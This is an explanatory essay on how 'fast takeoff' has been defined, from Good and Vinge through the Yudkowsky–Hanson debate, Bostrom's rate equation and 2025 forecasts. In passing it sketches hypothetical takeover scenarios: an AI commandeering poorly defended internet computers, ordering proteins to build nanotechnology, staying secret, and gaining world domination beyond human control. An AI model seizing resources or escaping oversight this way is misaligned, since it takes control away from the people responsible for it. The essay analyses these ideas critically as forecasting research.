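# How the meaning of "fast takeoff" in AI has changed, from days of self-improvement to years of automated research

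## What a claim about takeoff speed has to specify

An AI takeoff is the period in which artificial intelligence goes from roughly human-level ability, or some other stated starting point, to far beyond it. Writers usually describe its length in one word, "fast" or "slow", and the meaning of that word has shifted. In a blog debate with the economist Robin Hanson in late 2008, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky explained that by "fast" he meant "weeks or hours rather than years or decades". *Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025), part of the research behind the scenario *AI 2027*, gave a median length of about one year, with an 80% interval for the end date that ran from June 2027 to after 2100. People now use "fast takeoff" for both timescales.

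A timeline is how long it takes for a stated level of AI to arrive, whereas the length of a takeoff is how long the rise lasts once it has begun. A person can expect a long wait and then a short rise. In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) wrote that human-level AI within three decades would surprise him, but he thought it reasonable to suppose that going from AI smarter than the smartest human to AI vastly smarter still would take only years.

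Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do essentially all cognitive tasks as well as a human professional. Superintelligence (ASI) is AI that greatly surpasses humans at essentially all of them. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) defines it almost identically, as "much better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks". Not everyone uses the terms this way, so two forecasts that seem to disagree may be using different definitions.

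Recursive self-improvement is AI improving AI, with each improvement making the next one easier or quicker. Yudkowsky's *Hard Takeoff* (2008) compares it with money in bonds. If the owner spends the interest, the total return grows linearly, y = mt, where m is the yearly return. If the owner reinvests the interest in more bonds, growth is proportional to the total, dy/dt = my, and the solution is the exponential y = e^(mt). The equation doesn't specify how large m is, so someone who expects recursive self-improvement still has to find out whether each cycle takes days or decades.

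### What speed Good and Vinge gave

The idea of self-improving machines is older than the debate about how fast they would improve. Most later writers start from *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), by the statistician I. J. Good. In a passage that Chalmers quotes, Good defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Since designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better machines, and Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would follow and leave human intelligence far behind.

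That passage gives no duration. Good thought it more probable than not that someone would build the machine within the twentieth century, but that is a timeline, a prediction of when the machine would arrive, and it was wrong. Organism.earth's collection of quotes from Good also includes his guess that computer pulses might become a million times as fast as the brain's. That figure describes how fast a machine would think, which doesn't determine how fast it would improve, because a fast thinker may still have to wait for experiments and hardware.

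To get a duration out of Good's argument, someone has to add numbers. Chalmers separates the intelligence explosion from what he calls a speed explosion, an argument he traces to a 1985 article by the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff. Suppose that computing speed doubles with every two years of research work, and that from human level onward machines do the work. The first doubling takes two calendar years. The machine researchers then run twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that six months, and so on:

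2 + 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + … = 4 years.

Chalmers notes that if each generation is also 10% more intelligent than the last, speed and intelligence both pass every finite bound within four years. He grants that the laws of physics would limit both before then. The four years are twice the length of the first doubling, so a first doubling of two weeks would give a takeoff of four weeks. Good's loop is equally consistent with the 2008 claim and the 2025 claim.

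Vernor Vinge, the mathematician and science-fiction writer who introduced the term "singularity" for this event, came closer to giving a figure but did not commit to one. In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), he expected the change to be faster than any previous technical revolution, happening "perhaps in the blink of an eye". He asked what would happen "a month or two (or a day or two)" afterwards, and answered only by analogy with the rise of humankind. The paper also contains the phrase "a matter of hours", but it describes how the novelist Greg Bear depicted the change. Vinge was more definite about the arrival date, saying he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030.

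Vinge gave numbers twelve years later, in the slides for his *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005*. A hard takeoff lasts "perhaps less than 100 hours" and has no obvious precursors. A soft takeoff lasts years, and people might even disagree about when it began and ended. His example of a hard takeoff again comes from Bear, so the idea of a takeoff within a few hours seems to have been based more on fiction than on calculation at that point. Under these definitions, a takeoff of one or two years is soft, although in 2025 it would be called fast.

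### Five things to fix

Matthew Barnett (2020) compiled the definitions then in use in *Distinguishing definitions of takeoff* because the arguments confused him. When he asked people who defended "slow" or "fast" takeoff to make their terms precise, they meant something different from what he had thought. His list has about a dozen definitions, which can't be ranked from fastest to slowest because they measure different things. Comparing them suggests that a claim about takeoff speed has to specify five things before anyone can check it: the starting point, the end point, what is improving, what drives the improvement, and how speed is measured.

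The choice of starting point alone can halve the reported length of a takeoff. Kokotajlo and Lifland start the clock at the superhuman coder, an AI that does the coding work of an AI company's best engineers, faster and more cheaply. They assume that it arrives in March 2027, and their median date for superintelligence is then April 2028, thirteen months later. Between the two, they forecast an AI that matches the best human researchers in all of AI research, including coding, with a median date of July 2027, and one vastly better than those researchers, with a median date of November 2027. Starting the clock at the first of these stages would give a takeoff of nine months, and starting at the second would give five, even though the forecast is the same. Older scenarios often started with a less capable AI. *Foom & Doom 1*, a retrospective essay on them, describes a small team's system going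 from "unimpressive" to superintelligence in days, weeks or maybe months.

End points vary at least as much. Kokotajlo and Lifland stop when AI's lead over the best professional in every field is twice that professional's lead over the median one. Chalmers puts superintelligence at least as far above the most intelligent human as that human is above a mouse. In Barnett's account, the philosopher Nick Bostrom sets the end point at a machine that vastly exceeds the combined intellect of humanity. Nobody has a way to convert between these thresholds, though Chalmers's looks by far the most distant. Tobias Baumann, also on Barnett's list, distrusts thresholds altogether because he expects AI to pass humans in some domains while it still trails in others, so there may be no particular day when it becomes "human-level".

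A claim about takeoff speed also has to specify what is improving, a question that divided Hanson and Yudkowsky more than speed did. Yudkowsky expected a local takeoff, in which one system improves until the rest of the world can no longer control it. Hanson thought it unlikely that one project, or even a few, would get so far ahead of everyone else. Barnett classes Hanson's position as "slow" and has good reason to keep the quotation marks, because Hanson had argued that machine intelligence could make the economy double in a matter of months, which no economy has ever done. Yudkowsky was more flexible about duration than his phrase "weeks or hours" suggests. In *What I Think, If Not Why* (2008), he allowed that his argument would still hold if the rise took two years.

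A claim about takeoff speed has to specify what drives the improvement, because some feedback loops run faster than others. In *Hard Takeoff* the central driver is an AI that rewrites its own cognitive algorithms. Hanson had in mind whole brain emulation, software copies of human brains that join the workforce. Kokotajlo and Lifland consider AI systems that do a company's research and find better algorithms while the amount of computing power for training stays fixed. They chose software because a better algorithm can go into the next AI almost immediately, while a better chip design takes a long time to reach production at scale. Eric Drexler, an engineer who expects many specialized AI services rather than the one general system others expect, questions whether self-improvement is a yes-or-no property, since technology already helps to make better technology. He sees a scale from a whole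 world improving a system to a single system improving only itself, and a forecaster has to say where on that scale the forecast falls.

A claim about takeoff speed has to specify both what it measures and how it measures time. Bostrom uses calendar time, and his fast takeoff lasts minutes to days. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, uses world output, the total value of goods and services produced in the world in a year. He calls a takeoff slow if output completes a doubling over four years before it first doubles within one year. Barnett points out that, under this definition, someone could also expect output never to double within a year, a position he calls "no takeoff" and which is compatible with superintelligent computers. Baumann would track the share of economic activity that comes from autonomous AI systems, and would measure time in "economic time" or "political time",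 which adjust for how quickly the economy or society is changing anyway. Some critics of Bostrom would prefer to measure the work needed to make the systems safe. That is probably closest to what people worry about when they ask whether a takeoff is fast, but it is also the hardest of these quantities to measure.

### Smooth is not the same as slow

One further property often gets mixed up with duration. A takeoff is continuous if capability rises without large jumps, and discontinuous if it doesn't. Whether the rise is long or short is a separate fact about it, as two invented paths show:

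- Path A: ability climbs steadily, doubling every month for ten months, from 1 to 1,024.
- Path B: ability jumps overnight from 1 to 32, stands still for twenty years, then jumps overnight from 32 to 1,024.

Path A is continuous and finishes within a year. Path B is all jumps and takes two decades.

"Continuous" is also ambiguous. Barnett defines a continuous takeoff as one that stays roughly in line with what people would have expected by extrapolating from past progress. He built this definition on work by the researcher Katja Grace, who measures a discontinuity by how many years of earlier progress it is worth. Path A might well fail that test. If ability had doubled every two years until then, each month on Path A would deliver two years' worth of the old progress, yet the curve would have no jump. Barnett reports a related objection, that a function can be continuous without being gradual.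 He also concedes that extrapolation depends on which past period one uses, since a forecaster who projected the nineteenth century from the eighteenth would have missed the industrial revolution.

In the years after Christiano's definition, "slow takeoff" became a common name for a smooth takeoff. Raymond Arnold (2024), who writes on the forum LessWrong as Raemon, asked people to stop using the term this way in *“Slow” takeoff is a terrible term for “maybe even faster takeoff, actually”*. Arnold credits Christiano with popularizing the term and observes that Christiano happened to expect AI to arrive both more smoothly and later, though the two expectations don't have to go together. In a smooth takeoff, each generation of AI helps build the next, so the acceleration starts early, whereas in a sharp one nobody seriously applies AI to AI development until near the end. Arnold therefore weakly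 expects a smooth takeoff to take less calendar time.

The argument supports the claim that takeoff will end early better than the claim that it will be short, and Arnold's post doesn't distinguish the two. Suppose a smooth takeoff begins in 2028 and ends in 2032, while a sharp one begins in 2035 and lasts a week. The smooth takeoff lasts about two hundred times as long but ends over three years sooner. Whether it counts as "faster" depends on whether the word refers to the takeoff's length or to when it ends. One commenter who broadly agreed with the post had always taken "fast" to describe the slope of the curve, and so read Arnold's title differently from the way he meant it.

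Arnold expected policy makers to hear "slow takeoff" and conclude that AI was further off. To avoid this, he suggested saying "smooth" and "sharp", or else "soft" and "hard", which he thought had more history behind them. The second pair does have more history, but in Vinge's slides a soft takeoff takes years and a hard one takes less than 100 hours, so those terms would cause the same confusion about duration.

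## One system improving itself in weeks or hours (Yudkowsky, 2008)

The best-known description of a hard takeoff comes from "Recursive Self-Improvement", a post that Yudkowsky published on 1 December 2008. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) reprinted it with the rest of their exchange. Yudkowsky thought that AI development was likely to lead at some point to a "fast, local increase in capability", which he called FOOM. Within weeks or hours, one AI would become far smarter than anything else around and able to quickly produce technology that would take humans decades.

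His example of such technology was molecular nanotechnology, manufacturing with machinery the size of molecules. The AI might get it by ordering custom proteins over the internet from laboratories that deliver in 72 hours. Since delivery alone would take three days, "hours" can only describe how fast the AI's ability grows, not how fast it acts in the physical world. In the comments on his next post, Hanson suggested that taking over the world might require more than a few mail-order proteins. Yudkowsky replied that ribosomes, the parts of a cell that assemble proteins, are already fairly general molecular factories and can copy themselves. Hanson answered that Yudkowsky was still assuming an extreme degree of intelligence if a "week-old box" that had done nothing visible except order some proteins could turn them into an industry more powerful than the rest of the world.

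### How the loop closes

Yudkowsky's argument starts from the layers of work behind any solved problem. Building a bridge depends on knowledge of gravity, which comes from science, a set of methods for finding things out. Science depends in turn on the brain's own algorithms, which natural selection produced and nobody can observe by introspection. People improve bridges, physics and scientific method all the time, but the brain they use to do it has stayed roughly the same for ten thousand years.

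Suppose someone gives an AI an ordinary programming job: writing a better algorithm for storing and retrieving memories. If the AI's own memory runs on the old algorithm, it can install the new one in itself and start the next job with a better memory. It may then find an improvement that it would have missed before, install that too, and repeat the process. The AI is now improving the design of its own mind, as natural selection did for the brain.

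Yudkowsky thought self-improvement was likely either to stall or to run away, and he had real examples only of stalling. A compiler is a program that translates other programs into machine code, and some compilers also make the code run faster. Such a compiler can speed itself up once, perhaps by 50%, but processing itself again brings no further gain. EURISKO, a program by the AI researcher Douglas Lenat, could modify some of its own rules of thumb. The modified rules worked noticeably better and even produced a few further modifications, but then the improvement stopped. Yudkowsky expected any young AI to stall in the same way unless its programmers kept working on it. Eventually, he expected, it would find improvements large enough to lead to more improvements, and progress would run away.

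He thought a gentle rise between these two outcomes very unlikely, because the returns would have to diminish at exactly the right rate. His evidence was the history of optimization. Under about the same selection pressure throughout, brains had improved at a steady or slightly accelerating pace, with no visible slowdown before the human level. Human brains, which hardly changed, had then produced roughly exponential growth in technology. Yudkowsky argued that if technology starts to improve the intelligence that produces it, the result should be more extreme than either.

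*Hard Takeoff*, published a day later, adds sources of speed that don't depend on an AI rewriting itself. In one example, an AI running on a thousand processors would need fifty years to make the improvements it already has in mind. It then takes over poorly defended computers across the internet, or legally rents a great deal of computing power. Yudkowsky guessed that ten thousand times the computing power might make it only ten times as fast at improving itself. Fifty years of work would then take five, still much longer than weeks. But each later improvement would also run on ten thousand times as much hardware, and he thought this could be enough to turn a slow process into a runaway one. Another possible source is the speed of the hardware itself. Processors in 2008 performed about two billion steps a second, compared with about a hundred for a neuron, but nobody yet knew how to use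 that speed for thinking.

Yudkowsky expected the "real FOOM" to begin when the AI could do AI theory, for example by rewriting the field's standard textbook, though a cascade might already have begun at a more primitive stage. The takeoff would end near the limits of the AI's hardware at the time. Readers objected to the idea of a clear starting point. One commenter on *Hard Takeoff* pointed out that people had been using artificial intelligence for over fifty years, and asked why the takeoff didn't count as already under way. Tim Tyler raised a similar problem in *How Quickly Will Machine Intelligence Take Off?*, where he said the self-improving "seed" will probably be a company full of people and machines. If Google builds the AI that takes off, one could date the start to 1996, the year Tyler gives for Google's formation. The takeoff would then already have lasted fifteen years when he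 was speaking.

Yudkowsky was impatient with people who told him that humanity was already improving itself and so was already in an intelligence explosion. He insisted that inventing agriculture, and using the surplus to feed more inventors, differs from rewriting one's own source code, and he wanted to reserve the term "recursive self-improvement" for the rewriting. Later writers have sometimes used the term more broadly. Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* applies it "very inclusively", even to the stage at which humans still do almost all of the work. Under that usage, a company that writes its next model with some help from its current one is already engaged in recursive self-improvement, which Yudkowsky would have denied in 2008.

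### Returns on cognitive reinvestment

Yudkowsky returned to the subject in 2013 with a long technical report, *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*. Its central quantity is the return on cognitive reinvestment, meaning how much ability a mind gains by using some of its existing ability to improve itself. The LessWrong entry *intelligence explosion* similarly defines an explosion as what happens if a machine gets fast, consistent returns on such work over an extended period. The machine would most typically improve its software, but it could also seize computers, or solve protein folding and build much smaller computers.

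The simplest version needs only one number. In 2008 Yudkowsky borrowed the letter k from nuclear physics, where it stands for how many new neutrons each neutron in a chain reaction leads to. Here, let k be the amount of further improvement that each unit of improvement makes possible. The first round brings one unit, and the total after many rounds is 1 + k + k² + k³ + …

| Round | Gain, k = 0.5 | Total, k = 0.5 | Gain, k = 1.5 | Total, k = 1.5 |
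|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 2.5 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 1.75 | 2.25 | 4.75 |
| 4 | 0.125 | 1.875 | 3.375 | 8.125 |
| 10 | 0.002 | 1.998 | 38.4 | 113.3 |

The total never reaches 2 if k is 0.5, but it passes 1,000 in the sixteenth round if k is 1.5.

Yudkowsky's own figures for the nuclear case were much closer together, 0.9994 and 1.0006. After a hundred rounds the totals are about 97 and 103, so an observer could hardly tell the processes apart. But the first total can never exceed about 1,667, while the second grows without limit. This is why he expected a smooth underlying process to produce an abrupt change in behavior.

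Like Good's argument, the series gives no duration, because k doesn't determine how long a round takes. The estimate of "weeks or hours" requires a separate argument that an AI can find, test and install an improvement very quickly. Yudkowsky argued for this on the grounds that processors are faster than neurons, but that applies only to the thinking part of the work.

There is also no reason for k to stay constant. *why ai may not foom*, an essay on LessWrong, gives the example of a program that is 25% efficient. Its efficiency can double twice, and then there is nothing left to gain. The essay adds that programmers get their biggest gains from choosing the right general algorithm, and less and less from the details. This is a good objection to the idea that software can improve forever, but Yudkowsky's prediction didn't depend on that idea. He had already granted in *Hard Takeoff* that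 physics sets limits, and replied that they don't affect the prediction if they are very high compared with a human brain. An AI that could improve only fourfold would be a poor candidate for FOOM, but the 25% figure is made up, and nobody knew how much a real AI could improve.

The 2013 report looked for evidence about this in human evolution, and found the evidence harder to use than the 2008 posts had suggested. According to the announcement, *New report*, it allows that selection pressure on human ancestors was probably increasing, which would make the returns look better than they were. It also treats the difficulty of improving a mind by evolution, by human engineering and by AI engineering as three curves that almost certainly differ. There is also a selection effect, since only a species that evolved intelligence can ask how hard that was. The announcement calls the minimal conditions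 for starting a FOOM a "great open uncertainty", and the report's last section presents the whole subject as an open problem. Five years after the debate, Yudkowsky had described more clearly what someone would have to measure, but he still had no measurement of it.

### Hanson's objection

Hanson began his side of the debate with the business plan of an imaginary company, UberTool, which has found a set of tools that are good for improving one another. The company keeps the improved tools to itself and goes on improving them until its costs are so low that it can suddenly enter and dominate most industries. Hanson asked what it would take to convince a venture capitalist that this plan had even a tiny chance. He wrote that bursts of mutual improvement do happen, but they usually run out quickly, and no more than three in human history were large enough to change the growth rate of the world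 economy.

Hanson then gave the closest real case he knew. In 1962 the engineer Douglas Engelbart saw that computers would be unusually good at helping people build better computer tools, and he led a team that worked on this. In 1968 the team publicly demonstrated a mouse, hypertext and video conferencing, all far ahead of their time, but it lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and dispersed. Hanson doubted that a few more key insights, or even a trip forward in time to see modern software, would have saved it. He argued that most tools also need "thousands of small insights", which usually accumulate across a large community of builders and users. If the same is true of minds, a lone AI in a basement has the same problem as Engelbart's team, however clever its design. In 2010 Hanson made the same argument using cities. Nobody worries that one city will discover a brilliant theory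 of city design and use it to take over the world, because making a city work is mostly a matter of getting many details right.

Hanson also tested Yudkowsky's reading of history. If changes to the optimizer itself matter most, the arrival of human culture should have raised growth far more than anything after it. Hanson counted three great transitions, to humans, to farming and to industry, and the increases in growth rate looked about equally large. Writing appeared at roughly the same time as farming, but few people could write, and what they wrote didn't help anyone farm. He concluded that a machine able to change its own design would not necessarily know how to change it usefully. Yudkowsky answered that Hanson was overinterpreting him and said he hadn't even thought of farming as a major innovation. Hanson asked why anyone should expect a future change of this kind to cause a speedup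 if past speedups had no connection with such changes. This seems to me the weakest point in Yudkowsky's case, because he relied on history to claim that a gentle rise is unlikely.

Yudkowsky's main reply, on 3 December, was that improvements would be hard to share. Two AIs that see the same apple will each form a concept of it, but even if they run the same code, they will find it hard to exchange what they have learned without a special language. Sharing is much harder between different designs. In 2008 hardly any AI program imported knowledge that another had already learned, since it was easier to learn it again from raw data. He expected changes to source code to be harder still to trade. An AI that could understand another AI's improvement and fit it into a different design would already be able to do AI theory, and by then the takeoff would have started. Until then, each AI would keep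 its own improvements and the further gains they produced.

He also doubted that AI would arrive as many separate systems, each specialized in one field. He argued that human skill at something like biology research draws on a whole mind, so a machine with only that skill would be like an economy that can make toasters but not light bulbs.

Much of this argument rests on what AI programs were like in 2008. Yudkowsky acknowledged this and left it to Hanson to argue that they would change. He also allowed an exception for AIs that share a design and that their programmers have deliberately built to exchange what they learn. If most AIs were like that, the argument for a local takeoff would be much weaker.

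Yudkowsky didn't think people would be safe even if Hanson was right and a whole economy of AIs improved together. Biological brains couldn't install any of the improvements, so humans would be like a country that can't receive investment or adopt new technology. On this view, whether the takeoff is local affects which machines end up in control, but humans fall behind either way.

### Was "weeks or hours" a definition or a prediction?

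Yudkowsky's "weeks or hours" was both a definition and a prediction. He introduced the phrase to explain what he meant by "fast", a word he used in a sentence about what was likely to happen. He didn't calculate the timescale. *Hard Takeoff* rules out predicting the course of the takeoff mathematically, because of all the jumps, bottlenecks and windfalls along the way, and Yudkowsky wrote that he would "stick to qualitative predictions".

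A reader named Phil objected that someone who can't make quantitative predictions can't say that the takeoff might last an hour or a day but not six months. Yudkowsky replied with an analogy to an asteroid, saying that predicting exactly where it will go is a different problem from estimating the size of the gap it must pass through to hit the Earth. He claimed only that AI would miss the narrow range of speeds that humans find normal, and would be either so slow as to be stuck or so fast as to be FOOM.

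*What I Think, If Not Why* puts numbers on that range. A processor running at two billion steps a second performs about 10^15 sequential steps in a week, 10^17 in two years and 10^19 in a century. Yudkowsky called the stretch from a week to a century a narrow window. Suppose that a takeoff could need anything from 10^9 steps (half a second) to 10^29, and that every power of ten in between is equally likely. The window covers four of those twenty powers of ten, so a takeoff has a 20% chance of landing in it, a 30% chance of taking less than a week and a 50% chance of taking more than a century. Ignorance about the scale therefore gives some reason to expect a very short or very long takeoff, but no reason to favor a short one, for which Yudkowsky needed his evidence from evolution.

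The calculation also treats the human timescale as arbitrary. One reader argued that the AI's progress would start at human speed, because humans will do all the early work on it, possibly for many years, and it will then depend on the human economy for parts for a while. A takeoff of about a year, the kind people were forecasting in 2025, falls inside the window.

In the same post, Yudkowsky allowed for a two-year FOOM, although his definition had contrasted weeks or hours with years. Hanson immediately asked what would follow if the AI became visible after one year, since the world might then have another year to destroy it. Yudkowsky replied that they were still talking about a local FOOM, and that keeping a project secure for two years "may be difficult but is hardly unheard-of". Another commenter added that the longer a FOOM takes, the more likely it is that a second AI elsewhere is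 going through one too. The duration mattered more than Yudkowsky's allowance suggests, because a takeoff of a few hours leaves no one time to notice, copy or stop the leading AI, whereas in a two-year takeoff its lead depends on secrecy and on its rivals being slow.

Yudkowsky was firmer about the shape of the takeoff than about its length. His post of 3 December lists things that shouldn't happen if he is right. An AI that starts out stupid and improves itself to the level of a very smart human shouldn't stop there. An AI that its programmers push to human level and somewhat beyond shouldn't keep improving smoothly without gaining insight into its own workings. He allowed that programmers might push an AI to average human ability fairly smoothly, but he considered this less likely and said it would count somewhat against his view.

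### How others pictured it

Readers took the speed literally. Scott Alexander, a widely read blogger on the subject who had followed the 2008 debate, described a hard takeoff in *Should AI Be Open?* (2015). In his example, a toy AI is as smart as a cow on January 1. By February 1, it has proved the Riemann hypothesis, a famous unsolved problem about prime numbers, and started building a ring around the sun.

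Alexander's month is an example. He defines a hard takeoff without mentioning time, as a "subjective discontinuity" in how much ability a given amount of AI research produces. His example also starts at the level of a cow, well below human level, so his month covers a larger gain in ability than a takeoff measured from human-level AI would.

His reasons resemble Yudkowsky's. Evolution took twenty million years to get from cows to hominids with spears, but only a few tens of thousands to get from there to nuclear weapons. On an imaginary scale of intelligence across species, he puts cows at 90, chimpanzees at 99, *Homo erectus* at 99.9 and modern humans at 100, so nearly all the differences people care about fall within the last point. He suggests that if researchers can build an AI as intelligent as a cow, the rest may take little more than simulating more neurons. This mechanism differs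 from an AI rewriting its own design, because the researchers could do it themselves by changing one number in the code.

Alexander used the short duration to argue against OpenAI's newly announced plan to share its work so that many people would have AI. In a hard takeoff, he argued, sharing would be pointless because too little time would pass between the first useful AI and the point at which nobody controlled any AI. It would also be dangerous because safety testing would have to happen while the AI was only about as intelligent as a cow, and a careless group could download the same program and skip the tests. Both arguments assume a takeoff too short for people to react, such as one lasting a month.

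In 2015, Alexander credited the one-month picture to "Bostrom et al" and referred readers to Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* for the full argument. In a later essay, *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, Alexander gave Yudkowsky's process a much wider range, from a few hours to a few years depending on where the measurement starts.

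## Minutes to days between human level and superintelligence (Bostrom, 2014)

The book to which Alexander referred his readers contains the best-known classification of takeoff speeds. Bostrom (2014), in *Superintelligence*, sorts takeoffs into three classes by how long they last:

- fast: minutes, hours or days
- moderate: months or years
- slow: decades or centuries

None of Bostrom's three classes includes weeks. This is probably an oversight, because his next chapter counts "hours, days, or weeks" as fast, which would make Yudkowsky's "weeks or hours" fast too. A one-year takeoff is moderate either way, and Bostrom works through a one-year example under that name. Kokotajlo, who later co-wrote *Takeoff Forecast*, described the three classes on the website AI Impacts as "seemingly in line with common usage", and added that the criteria for saying a takeoff had happened were generally ambiguous.

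For Bostrom, the takeoff starts when a machine roughly matches the general intellectual ability of a representative adult who has the information and tools available in developed countries. It ends at "strong superintelligence", a level vastly above the combined intellectual ability of all humanity. He measures both against the people of 2014, so the end point doesn't move if humans become more capable.

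Bostrom's takeoff covers a wider range of capability than most other definitions do. It starts at the level of a representative adult, which is lower than that of an AI that matches professionals at essentially all cognitive tasks. It also ends higher than usual, with an AI that outclasses everyone on Earth put together. Earlier in the book, Bostrom defines superintelligence as an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all domains, and an AI could meet that definition long before it reached this end point. A fast takeoff in his sense covers the whole range in a few days at most.

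### Time to respond, and time for rivals to catch up

The three classes differ in how much people could do about a takeoff while it was happening. In a slow one, governments could negotiate treaties, universities could train new kinds of experts, and people could try several approaches in turn. Bostrom expected most preparations made beforehand to become obsolete as better ideas appeared. In a moderate takeoff, people could use existing institutions and security systems but wouldn't have time to build new ones. Workers who had lost their jobs to digital minds might still protest and win higher unemployment benefits. In a fast takeoff, Bostrom wrote, "Nobody need even notice anything unusual before the game is already lost." The outcome would depend almost entirely on what people had prepared in advance.

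The speed of takeoff also affects whether one project can gain what Bostrom calls a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to allow complete world domination. To estimate how far ahead a leading project might be, he looked at six technologies over which the United States and the Soviet Union competed. The second country was behind by roughly 49 months for the fission bomb, 36 for the fusion bomb, 4 for launching a satellite, 1 for launching a person, 4 for the intercontinental missile and 60 for missiles with several independently aimed warheads. Even the shortest gap is longer than a fast takeoff, so the first project would almost certainly finish before the second had started. In a slow takeoff, several projects would be advancing toward superintelligence at the same time.

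A moderate takeoff may or may not leave one project far ahead of its rivals, and Bostrom's one-year example shows why comparing the leader's head start with the takeoff's duration isn't enough to tell. Suppose a project takes nine months to get from human level to the crossover, the point after which the AI does most of the work of improving itself and progress speeds up, and another three months to reach strong superintelligence. A rival starts six months later. Both takeoffs are under way for half a year, but the leader finishes in month 12, three months before the rival reaches its own crossover.

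With a lead of one month, the result is much less clear. The rival would pass its crossover in month 10 and be two months into the steep part when the leader finished. Whether the leader could then disable it depends on how much ability an AI gains in the final month, which the one-year length doesn't determine.

### The rate equation

Bostrom describes the speed of improvement with two quantities. Optimization power is the amount of design effort, weighted by its quality, that goes into making the system more intelligent. Recalcitrance is the system's resistance to improvement. If I is intelligence, O is optimization power and R is recalcitrance, then

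dI/dt = O/R.

An AI system's intelligence rises quickly if a lot of skilled effort goes into improving it, if it is easy to improve, or both. The difficulty of improving it, which Bostrom calls recalcitrance, can change along the way. His example is a jigsaw puzzle, in which the edges are easy, the middle is harder, and the last pieces are easy again because few places remain.

The effort comes from three sources, the system itself, the project that is building it, and the rest of the world:

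O = O(system) + O(project) + O(world).

At first the system contributes very little to its own improvement. The crossover comes when it contributes more than the project building it and the rest of the world combined. From then on, a gain in intelligence also greatly increases the effort available for the next improvement.

In the simplest case, the system supplies all the effort, in proportion to its intelligence, so that O = I, and recalcitrance is a constant k. Then dI/dt = I/k, the same form as Yudkowsky's equation for reinvested interest, so intelligence grows exponentially as I = Ae^(t/k), where A is the initial intelligence. Each doubling takes the same time, about 0.69k.

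Now suppose that the system becomes easier to improve as it becomes more intelligent, with recalcitrance falling as 1/I. Dividing I by 1/I gives

dI/dt = I².

If intelligence starts at I₀, the solution is I = I₀/(1 − I₀t). The denominator reaches zero at t = 1/I₀, so the equation makes intelligence infinite after a finite time. Each doubling takes half as long as the one before, as in Solomonoff's speed explosion.

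Bostrom's own numerical example also includes human help. Before the crossover, people supply a constant effort c, and the system doubles in ability every 18 months. With recalcitrance at 1/I, that gives dI/dt = cI. Once the system contributes too, the equation becomes dI/dt = (c + I)I, and at the crossover the two contributions are equal, so I = c. Solving it from there gives these times:

| Ability compared with the crossover | Months after the crossover |
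|---|---|
| 2 times | 7.5 |
| 4 times | 12.2 |
| 8 times | 14.9 |
| 16 times | 16.4 |
| 1,000 times | 17.97 |
| Infinite | 18 |

Growth from a thousand times to a million times the crossover level takes about 19 hours. A forecaster who measured from the crossover would call this takeoff moderate, while one who measured from the thousandfold point would call it fast. Bostrom notes that real growth would depart from the equation as the system approached physical limits, if not sooner, so the last rows are not literal predictions.

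### What the equation leaves out

Like the equation for reinvested interest, these solutions give no duration until someone specifies the units of time. Suppose, for illustration, that strong superintelligence is a thousand times human level. In the exponential case, the takeoff then lasts a week if k is one day, seven years if k is one year, and about seventy years if k is ten years. The same equation can therefore describe fast, moderate and slow takeoffs.

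The 18 months in Bostrom's example, like the four years in the speed explosion, come from an assumption. In his model, the time from the crossover to infinity always equals the doubling time before the crossover, and he set that doubling time at 18 months because it was roughly in line with past progress in chips and software.

Nobody has measured the other quantities either. A LessWrong post, *What is optimization power, formally?*, calls Bostrom's definition of optimization power an "empty definition" because it relies only on the rate of change and recalcitrance, which are equally vague. This is a fair criticism of the equation as a forecasting tool. Bostrom admits that the equation is "merely qualitative" until someone says how to quantify its terms. MIRI's *Davis on AI capability and motivation*, a defense of the book by the research institute Yudkowsky helped found, likewise treats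 the equations as a toy model for laying out possibilities.

The scale used to measure intelligence can also change the apparent shape of growth. Forethought gives the example of chess programs, whose Elo ratings have risen roughly in a straight line. Elo is the logarithm of a more basic measure of playing strength, and on that measure the programs have improved exponentially.

The assumption that recalcitrance falls as 1/I also has weak support. Bostrom infers it from the steady 18-month doubling, assuming that the effort behind the doubling stayed constant. In an endnote, he concedes that the money and people devoted to making chips had grown, so chips alone hadn't improved that fast for a given amount of effort. He thought an 18-month doubling at constant effort might be more plausible with software advances included. If it doesn't hold even then, recalcitrance falls more slowly than 1/I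 or doesn't fall at all. If recalcitrance rises in proportion to I, a system that supplies all its own effort improves only linearly.

Another problem with the infinite result is that the equation lets every gain feed back into the process immediately. Real AI systems improve in rounds, and each round of design, training and testing takes time. Forethought shows that growth can't become infinite in a finite time unless the length of a round shrinks toward zero quickly enough. If rounds have a minimum length, growth may still be faster than exponential, but it will remain finite at any given time.

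Bostrom took very short times seriously because he thought that doublings might take "mere seconds" in some scenarios if the improvements came from better algorithms or from existing computers and data. Building new chips or factories would take longer. This argument, like Yudkowsky's comparison of processors with neurons, is about how fast machines work and is separate from the equation.

### Which speeds Bostrom thought likely

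Bostrom wrote that a takeoff, if one occurred, would "likely be explosive". He considered a slow takeoff improbable but said it couldn't be ruled out, and he didn't say whether a fast or a moderate one was more likely. He defined a fast takeoff as one lasting "minutes, hours, or days" and took that possibility seriously, but both of his worked numerical examples, the one-year race and the 18-month curve, last far longer.

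Even a moderate takeoff was a bold forecast at the time. Bostrom reported surveys that asked AI experts how soon superintelligence would follow a machine able to do most human jobs as well as a typical person. The combined sample gave a 10% chance that it would follow within two years and a 75% chance that it would follow within 30 years. Bostrom put more probability on a short gap than the experts did. He also admitted that there was no historical precedent for a change this large at either a fast or a moderate speed.

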